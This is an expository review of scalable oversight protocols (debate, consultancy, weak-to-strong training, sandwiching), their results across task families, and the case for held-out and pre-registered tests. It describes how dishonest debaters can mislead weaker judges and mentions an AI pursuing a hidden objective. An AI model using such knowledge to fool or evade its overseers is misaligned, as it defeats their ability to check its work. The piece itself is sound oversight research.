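# Held-out and pre-registered tests of whether AI oversight protocols generalize

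## What is an oversight protocol, and how is one tested today?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors at the task. Developers train today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards answers that merely look right. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for getting reliable verdicts in such cases. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, uses it to evaluate or train a stronger model, usually with help from AI systems that the judge has no reason to trust.

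Researchers have proposed and tested such protocols since at least 2018. Designers often adjust a protocol based on its results on a few kinds of task, then report its results on those same kinds, which leaves open whether it would work on other kinds. Held-out tests and pre-registered predictions are two ways to find out.

Any test of a protocol needs ground truth, meaning correct answers that the experimenters know and the judge does not. The tasks that most need oversight have none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of deciding whether a new AI system is pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its behaviour on honesty tests, and then have to judge how much these reveal about its objectives. There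 are no known correct answers to check that judgement against either, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways. In physics, later experiments tend to expose such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment might come to light only after the system is in use.

So experimenters use substitute tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds: tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, and finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen in training. Both kinds have known answers, but they are at best similar to the tasks that matter.

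### Three ways to supervise a stronger model

Debate is the best known protocol. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about travel, only to follow one line of argument to a point they can assess. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say explicitly that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question,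 so it could hold for questions about holidays but not for mathematical proofs.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, without an opponent, while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and assigned the expert the wrong answer half of the time. They wanted to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which an adviser argues fluently for whatever answer it gives. In their experiment, human debaters argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. However, assigning the answer at random makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50% however good the consultant is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recognised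 this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where they called it a probably weak baseline and added open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer it argues for. A judge who always believes the consultant then does as well as the consultant, so a protocol that beats open consultancy has achieved more.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a current experiment in this style. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a competitive programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A critic states whether it agrees and argues its case, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The ground truth comes from test cases for the programming problems and a hidden target grid for the puzzles. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same proposer but no critic.

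Weak-to-strong training involves no argument at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor's labels without inheriting the supervisor's mistakes. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples. Next they trained a large model (the student) on those imperfect labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which the research group EleutherAI writes out as follows:

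PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. On a range of language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4. PGR is more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is small. One point of student accuracy moves it by 0.03 in this example, but by 0.5 if the supervisor and ceiling are only two points apart. More importantly, nobody can calculate PGR without the correct answers, because they define the ceiling.

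### Sandwiching

The standard way to set up a test with known answers is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about illness and treatment but by default wrote like a random internet user. The test was whether people with no medical training could get good health advice out of it. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the people supervising it and that of clinicians. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should take no part in training and that none of their data should be used in it, because otherwise the experiment would no longer resemble the future case in which there are no experts to ask.

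*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic based on the proposal. To simplify it, the researchers replaced the experts with existing answer keys and let participants chat with the model but not retrain it. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story properly.

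Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The results below are the average accuracy of individual participants unless a row is labeled otherwise.

| Condition in Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
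| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Human experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted participants beat the model's best score on its own by about 10 points on both tasks. With 100 questions, chance could shift a score near 75% by around four points either way, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. There is also a selection effect, because Bowman and colleagues counted only four of the five people on each task. They excluded the fifth, who did so well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) that the model was no longer more capable than the participant. *Confirmation bias*, a later reanalysis by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), found that participants' prior knowledge probably contributed to the gain.

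Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to non-experts who want a model to write the requirements for a website. In most of the runs, another model played the non-expert. Their main comparison has 37 cases, all websites.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Bowman and colleagues describe a research programme built on sandwiching, with two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model by prompting, questioning or training it until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts then grade the outcome. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' grades to revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends with researchers judging whether any technique of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how much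 harm the failures would do.

The stated aim is a technique that lets people get the inner loop right "on the first attempt", across a wide range of tasks and with no feedback from the outer loop. A high score after many rounds is not enough, because the outer loop depends on experts who know better than the model. Once a model outperforms every expert, nobody can grade its work.

This is awkward, because researchers need the outer loop to develop the technique. Suppose a team tries debate on reading-comprehension questions and the judges get 68% right. The team reads the transcripts, sees that judges make up their minds too early, requires at least three rounds and gets 72%. Then it notices that dishonest debaters bury the key passage under long quotations, caps the length of quotations and gets 76%. Each change has a sensible reason. But the team kept the changes that raised the score on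 reading comprehension and dropped the ones that didn't, so the protocol now carries information from the answer key. Some of that information may apply to debate in general, but some is bound to be specific to reading comprehension, and the team can't tell the proportions from the 76% score.

Real studies involve many choices that can tilt results in a protocol's favour. Michael and colleagues ran pilots to settle their debate rules before they began collecting data in February 2023, but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, while they were still collecting data. Elasky and colleagues tried two prompts with the same pair of models on the same programming problems. On a measure of how well the judge sorts right solutions from wrong ones, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with their main prompt and by 7.3 points with a simpler one. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training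 when the student scored best against the correct answers raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They pointed out that this is not a valid method, since a real supervisor would not have the answers. These examples don't show that the published results are wrong, but they do show that small choices can move a score about as much as the protocol itself does, and anyone who makes those choices with the answer key in view will tend to favour the protocol.

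### New questions and new families

Machine learning researchers commonly guard against part of this problem by scoring the final system on questions that nobody used in development. Bowman and colleagues followed this practice to the extent that they ran their experiments on the "validation" portion of each dataset, because researchers in the field are not supposed to read the test portion. Fresh questions reveal when a protocol succeeded through luck with one sample or through quirks of particular items.

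New questions from the same task family can't reveal that a protocol works only on that kind of task. A task family is a set of tasks that share a subject, a format and a source of ground truth, so the new questions have all the features that the protocol may have come to depend on. In the debates that Michael and colleagues staged, debaters could support their claims with certified quotations from a story that the judge could not see. Every other question in the dataset also comes with a story to quote from, but a mathematics problem doesn't. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings on debate come from settings like this one, where the judge has no access to the reference text. Testing a thousand more questions of that type would measure the benefit more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether debate helps a judge who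 can see everything and isn't clever enough to judge the answer.

Participants in the sandwiching experiment developed different techniques for its two tasks, although both counted as chatting with the model. On QuALITY, they learned to ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story. On MMLU, which has no story to check, they asked the model about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions. They reset it an average of 2.0 times per dialogue on MMLU and 0.1 times on QuALITY, where the time limit was probably part of the reason they did so less often. Rules written after watching only one of the groups would have worked badly for the other.

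Burns and colleagues ran a partial test on new families. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but kept GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Those tasks differ in subject, from ethics to sentiment, but all are yes-or-no classification, so the format was not new.

Cotra hoped that if tools helped less capable people match more capable ones "across multiple domains" and at several levels of ability, the tools would keep working when the model slightly surpasses the best humans. That inference is much weaker if the designers tuned the tools on each of those domains.

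The first remedy is to hold some families back. The designers develop the protocol on the others and test it on the held-out families only after declaring it finished. Bowman and colleagues planned something similar for their participants, who had seen the correct answer after every question. In later work, participants would practise on a different task from the one that counted.

The second is to write the prediction down before the results are in. Otherwise, even on a new family, a team can choose its comparison after seeing the results. On MMLU, the model alone beat the average unaided participant by 8 points but only tied with the unaided participants' weighted majority vote, at 66% each. Sandwiching requires the model to be more capable than its supervisors, and whether it was on MMLU depends on which of these two baselines is used. A team can't choose the baseline afterwards if a dated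 record already states the protocol, the baseline, how much the protocol should improve on it, and what result would count as failure.

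## Does a protocol that works in one domain work in others?

Researchers have studied debate more than any other oversight protocol. They have tried it on stories, science exams, logic, mathematics, images, code and visual puzzles, with very uneven results. The studies also differ in who judges, what the judge can see and which baseline they compare debate with, so a difference between two results may not come from the task.

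### Reading comprehension

The early results come from QuALITY, the dataset of long stories used in the sandwiching experiment, and the first were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read each story and argued for either a right or a wrong answer, attaching up to three extracts. Crowd workers then chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Seeing the extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

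One possible reason was that the debaters did not respond to each other's arguments. The group therefore added a round of counter-arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this change with 16 selected judges, who had five minutes per judgement. The added round made no reliable difference either.

Results improved once judges could not see the story at all. In debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, mostly experienced debaters, judges did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two were equally good). That advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges did better with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest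 one (74%). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive, and debate again beat consultancy with both human and model judges.

| QuALITY study | Judges | Access to story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
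| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Five minutes | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | None | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | None | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | None | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | None | 48% | 54% | 76% |

It's hard to say exactly why the results went from null to positive, because the debaters, the baseline and the judge's access to the story all changed. But a judge who could look at the story was already right three-quarters of the time, while one who couldn't started near 50%, so debate had far more room to improve the second judge's accuracy.

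Much of the benefit of debate may have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the verified quotations did better than judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments. The crowd workers in the first study showed the same pattern. In this family, debate may therefore work mainly because two well-informed debaters search for the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

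The consultancy baseline also made debate look better. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which alone holds consultancy's accuracy close to 50%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads independent cases for both answers but neither side replies to the other. On easy questions, judge accuracy was 82.5% with debate, 73.5% with ordinary consultancy and 82.2% with double consultancy. On hard questions, it was 65.7%, 56.7% and 62.0%. Debate led ordinary consultancy by 9 points on both sets, and most of that lead came from the judge seeing a case for each answer.

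### Tasks where the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, to see whether it also helps a judge who has all the information but understands less of it. In three tasks, the judge could not see the source article. Five were closed tasks, which had no article: school mathematics, formal logic, exam questions, common misconceptions and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The ninth used images, which the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

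Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. It did much less well against a judge simply answering alone:

- **Hidden article:** Debate beat answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B. Reading the full article beat both.
- **Closed tasks:** GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not reliably gain (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than without it.
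- **Images:** The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

Debate's advantage over consultancy carried over from QuALITY to eight other tasks, but its advantage over no debate mostly did not carry over to tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Reporting only the comparison with consultancy would have made debate look successful in every domain.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose its side. On closed tasks it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted its choice, whether right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the choice, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Because the model was right 84% of the time, a sceptical judge is more accurate than one who always agrees only if it rejects wrong choices at more than five times the rate at which it rejects right ones.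 Overall, open debate was about as accurate as open consultancy for the strongest judge on these tasks and less accurate for the weaker ones. Open debate might still be the better source of training rewards, if rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding reward from a right one.

### Code and visual puzzles

Elasky and colleagues published the most detailed current evidence in May 2026. Their experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and the baseline was open consultancy, so neither hidden information nor forced advocacy could produce a gain.

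Their measure is macro-F1. For one class of solutions, such as the wrong ones, F1 combines how many the judge catches with how often its accusations are right:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves everything has 75% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who approves 65 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones has 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.73. The second judge's accuracy is only 5 points higher, but its macro-F1 is 30 points higher, so gains in macro-F1 are not comparable with the accuracy gains in the other studies.

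In the table below, the gain is debate's lead over open consultancy in macro-F1 points, with a 95% interval. The last two columns show the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
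| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The simpler prompt roughly halves the first gain, so gains in the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. The other two results rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. Both failures are on code, but so is one of the successes, so the task family did not determine the outcome even with the protocol held fixed.

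Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two failed pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, for instance by running the critic's counterexample through the code, rather than summarize them as testimony. In the failed pairings, judges did less checking of their own once they had a critic's input. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two pairings gained nothing, so this more obvious predictor didn't work.

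The back-and-forth seems to make little difference. A critic's opening statement alone did as well as the full exchange in every successful pairing. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis that their experiments support, not an established law, because they had only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten. The team compared at least three candidate measures, so finding one that fits is not very surprising. The two parts of the condition also failed together, so no pairing shows what happens when only one holds. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

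A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the gap directly. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had done the arguing. Macro-F1 barely changed under debate, from 0.833 to 0.837, but rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy, which cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Kenton and colleagues' data also provide some support for the second part of the condition. They read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong and attributed 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

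The team had earlier tested debate on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, and got the opposite result. Judges approved 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blamed the answer key. They reviewed the tasks and flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140, including one whose instructions implied a list of ten dates while its test required nine. They also ran pilot debates on mathematics but left it out, because a solution could reach the right final number through a step that nobody had checked. These reasons are sensible, but the team had seen debates on both kinds of task before deciding which to report, so the published results may make debate look more reliable than it is.

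### Expert questions

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, tests the same models and protocols on three sets of questions: GPQA, the broader SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. All three consist of difficult multiple-choice questions, so they are very similar for separate task families. The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In ordinary debate, each model defended its first answer, while in disagreement resolution the models spent up to five turns looking for the crux of their dispute and could change their minds. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

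Averaged over two judges and two pairs of experts, the accuracies were:

| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| Double consultancy | 56% | 59% | 55% |
| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| Better of the two experts | 63% | 69% | 62% |

Debate tied with double consultancy on GPQA but trailed it by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where judges would have done better by choosing between the two experts at random. A team that had developed debate on GPQA would have had no warning of this. Disagreement resolution beat debate overall, 62.1% to 49.2%, but its lead over double consultancy shrank from 15 points to 6 and then became a 6-point deficit.

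Disagreement resolution is also a weaker form of oversight than it looks from the headline figure. The experts agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then almost always accepted their agreed answer. The result therefore depends on the experts reasoning honestly, which the researchers assume. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who seem to have been able to use the arguments.

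### People and models as judges

In most of the recent studies, a weak language model stands in for the human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested that substitution in October 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and no text was hidden from the judges.

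People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant assigned to one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that debate can help people even when nothing is hidden. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the 9-point gap between the final scores could be chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

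The contrast with models is less clear than the title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, five commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told half of the model judges to hold the false belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but barely changed it for the other three. A model told to hold a false belief may not respond to arguments as a person who holds it would. The study does show that results from one model judge can't be assumed to hold for another, let alone for people.

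### What explains the differences?

Hidden information explains much of the difference between domains. Kenton and colleagues used the same debaters and judges across domains, and debate had a clear advantage over the judge answering alone mainly when the judge couldn't see the article the debaters could see. But Elasky and colleagues found large gains without hidden information, so it isn't necessary.

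Debate often leads consultancy by a large margin because consultants must defend an assigned answer, and double consultancy removes much of that lead. That requirement can't explain the gains over open consultancy on code and puzzles, where nobody was assigned an answer.

Debate can fail to help when the capability gap between debaters and judge is too small or too large. As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself on closed tasks, presumably because the debaters knew little that it didn't. Gemma 7B gained nothing either, probably because it couldn't follow the arguments. A bigger gap gives the critic more to contribute but makes its contribution harder to check. Using human judges doesn't remove this problem. People judged better than models in Khan and colleagues' debates, but they were also the judges in both null results of 2022.

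The critic-judge condition can explain most of these results. A debater who has read the story can tell right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who hasn't, and verified quotations give the judge something to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, one expert was always right, but the judge probably couldn't tell which. However, this explanation came after the results, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition doesn't apply cleanly to debates with two assigned sides. The explanation would be more convincing if someone used it to predict results on a new family before running the test.

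For now, a good result on one task family is weak evidence about the next. Debate does tend to beat assigned consultancy across families, but most protocols would be expected to clear that low baseline. Against stronger baselines, debate's result has varied from a large gain to no gain or a loss across sets of programming problems and pairs of models, and from a tie to a large loss across sets of exam questions. Measuring the critic and the judge on the new family would probably predict debate's result there better than its score on the old one. Comparing how well they classify answers requires an answer key for the new family. Without one, researchers can still read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but not whether the judge should trust the critic.

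## Why does it matter whether the protocol was fixed before the test tasks were seen?

Anyone who tests an oversight protocol has to choose the prompts, the number of turns, the judge, the baseline, the measure of success, the rules for excluding participants or questions, and the task families to report. With only two options for each, these seven choices allow 2⁷ = 128 different studies of the same idea. Many of these would be reasonable, but the results should not influence which one the team carries out and publishes.

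In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a problem that is subtler than running many analyses and reporting the best, and that they think is far more common. A researcher runs a single, sensible analysis, but would have chosen a different one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices about how to analyse it. If the researcher settles φ in advance, the usual statistics apply. Often, though, the choices depend on the data, so the result is really T(y; φ(y)), and the researcher never notices because they see only one dataset.

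One of their examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Both found significant effects, and both choices of days were defensible. The same thing could easily happen with debate. Researchers who found that debate helped only on long stories could explain that there is more text to search, while those who found that it helped only on short ones could explain that judges can follow the argument.

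Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, describe procedural overfitting, in which a researcher with too many options can fit the noise in the data, just as a statistical model with too many adjustable parameters does. They cite a demonstration that moderate flexibility can raise the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to above 60%. They also cite a survey in which 38% of psychologists admitted to deciding whether to exclude data only after looking at the results.

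### An exclusion made with the data in view

Bowman and colleagues openly reported an exclusion of this kind in their sandwiching experiment, where they left out the strongest participant in each group of five. They had a good reason, but they based the exclusion on scores from the unassisted questions, which came last.

Including the fifth participant raises the unassisted averages. On MMLU, the four remaining participants averaged 57.2% and the fifth scored 84%, so the average for all five is (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6%. On QuALITY, the average rises from 48.6% to 56.7%. The model's lead over unassisted people then falls from 8.4 points to 3.0 on MMLU and from 18.3 to 10.2 on QuALITY.

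The exclusion also increased the measured benefit of the model's help. The four MMLU participants gained 18.2 points on average, but the fifth started at 84% and could have gained at most 16. Including that person would have lowered the average gain to 17.8 points with a perfect assisted score, or 14.6 with no improvement. On the same assumptions, the reported QuALITY gain of 28.2 points would have fallen to between 22.6 and 24.8. But including two such strong participants would probably have raised the assisted averages and made people with the model look even better compared with the model alone. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the exclusion.

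Bowman and colleagues call the selection effect "real but unavoidable", which seems too pessimistic. They could have screened people before the experiment, using separate questions and a written cut-off. Applying a cut-off to the baseline scores themselves makes the baseline slightly too low, because it removes people who had good luck and keeps people who had bad luck.

### How much does picking the best variant inflate its score?

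Suppose a team tries 20 variants of debate, made from two prompts, two lengths and five judge models, and none is better than the baseline. Each variant's measured benefit has a standard error of 3 points, so chance typically moves it about 3 points up or down. A test with 200 questions gives roughly this precision when accuracy is near 75% and the baseline's accuracy is already known.

How good will the best of the 20 look? Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution, in units of the standard error:

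expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 20 this gives 1.87, and 1.87 × 3 = 5.6, so the best variant will on average appear 5.6 points better than the baseline, even though its expected gain on fresh data is zero. There is also about a 40% chance that the best variant will be more than 5.9 points ahead, which would pass a conventional significance test if the other 19 went unreported. This matters even in a short search. The best of 5 useless variants appears 3.5 points better on average, and the best of 100 appears 7.5 points better.

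These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent. Variants tested on the same questions share some of their luck, which makes the inflation smaller. If half of the variance is shared, the inflation falls from 5.6 points to 4.0.

Picking the best variant is still worthwhile when the variants really differ. Suppose their true benefits vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, as large as the measurement error. On average, the winner will then appear 7.9 points better, but its true benefit will be about 4 points. The team has found a good variant, but it should expect only about half the measured improvement on the next test.

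Something similar happens on public leaderboards. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for a company with models on the leaderboard, also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

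The team can easily remove this inflation by running the winning variant once on new questions from the same family, or reduce it by using more questions from the start. Using four times as many questions halves both the standard error and the inflation.

### Effects that are real but local

New questions from the same task family can't show that a real benefit is limited to that family. Suppose all 20 variants tell debaters to quote the hidden story, and quoting has a true benefit to judges of 4 points on reading comprehension and none on tasks without a text. The table compares this protocol with a useless one and with one that helps by 4 points on every task. It shows the average measured benefit of the variant that did best in development.

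| True benefit | Development questions | New questions, same family | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 points, development family only | 9.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 points everywhere | 9.6 | 4 | 4 |

The last two rows differ only in the last column, so only the new family can tell those two protocols apart.

Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures with different shares from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. The models did get better at Arena-style questions, so they would also have scored higher on new ones.

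Testing on a new task family reveals a local effect only if the family lacks the feature that the protocol depends on. A second set of hidden stories would share that feature, so it would show the same 4-point gain. The test also needs enough questions, because with a standard error of 3 points, a protocol with no benefit on the new family would still appear to gain 4 points or more by chance about one time in eleven. One new family may also be unusual in its own way, so the team must separately decide how many families to use.

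### Does it matter when the evidence arrived?

Suppose two teams publish the same debate protocol with the same score on the same mathematics problems. One team finished the protocol before looking at any mathematics, while the other adjusted it on those problems. Since the protocols are identical, they will do equally well on any future task, so it's not obvious why the order should matter.

Some philosophers think it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the data were seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell gave special weight to successful predictions and John Stuart Mill replied that they impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". In Keynes's view, people who propose a hypothesis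 in advance usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason and the data support the hypothesis, and the timing adds nothing.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, don't claim that dates matter in themselves. They suggest that fitting a hypothesis to known data is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, and that a successful prediction is a sign that overfitting hasn't happened. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything before building hers. If they propose the same theory, the history makes no difference to which of them we should believe. It also makes no difference if we can inspect both theories and calculate how much each is likely to have overfitted. For curves drawn through data points, the Akaike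 information criterion does this:

score = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting curve − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible curve fits the points better but incurs a penalty for each parameter. When we can't do this calculation, Penny's success is better evidence against overfitting than Annie's, because Annie would have achieved a good fit whether or not she had overfitted.

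Oversight protocols are usually like the last case. For example, nobody knows k for a prompt that someone rewrote in plain English after reading 200 transcripts. In the example of the two teams, the first team's success is good evidence about the protocol, so it should raise our confidence in both copies. If only the second team had published, we would have the same protocol and the same score but much less reason to expect the score to hold up.

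Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says philosophers widely criticize the idea that prediction is intrinsically better than fitting a hypothesis to known data, but widely accept that it indicates some other virtue. Dellsén also explains that it matters whether someone used the data to design the hypothesis, not when the data came into existence. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it still supported general relativity because Einstein apparently hadn't built the theory around it. Similarly, questions from 2022 can be a fair test of a protocol from 2026 if results on those questions played no part in its design.

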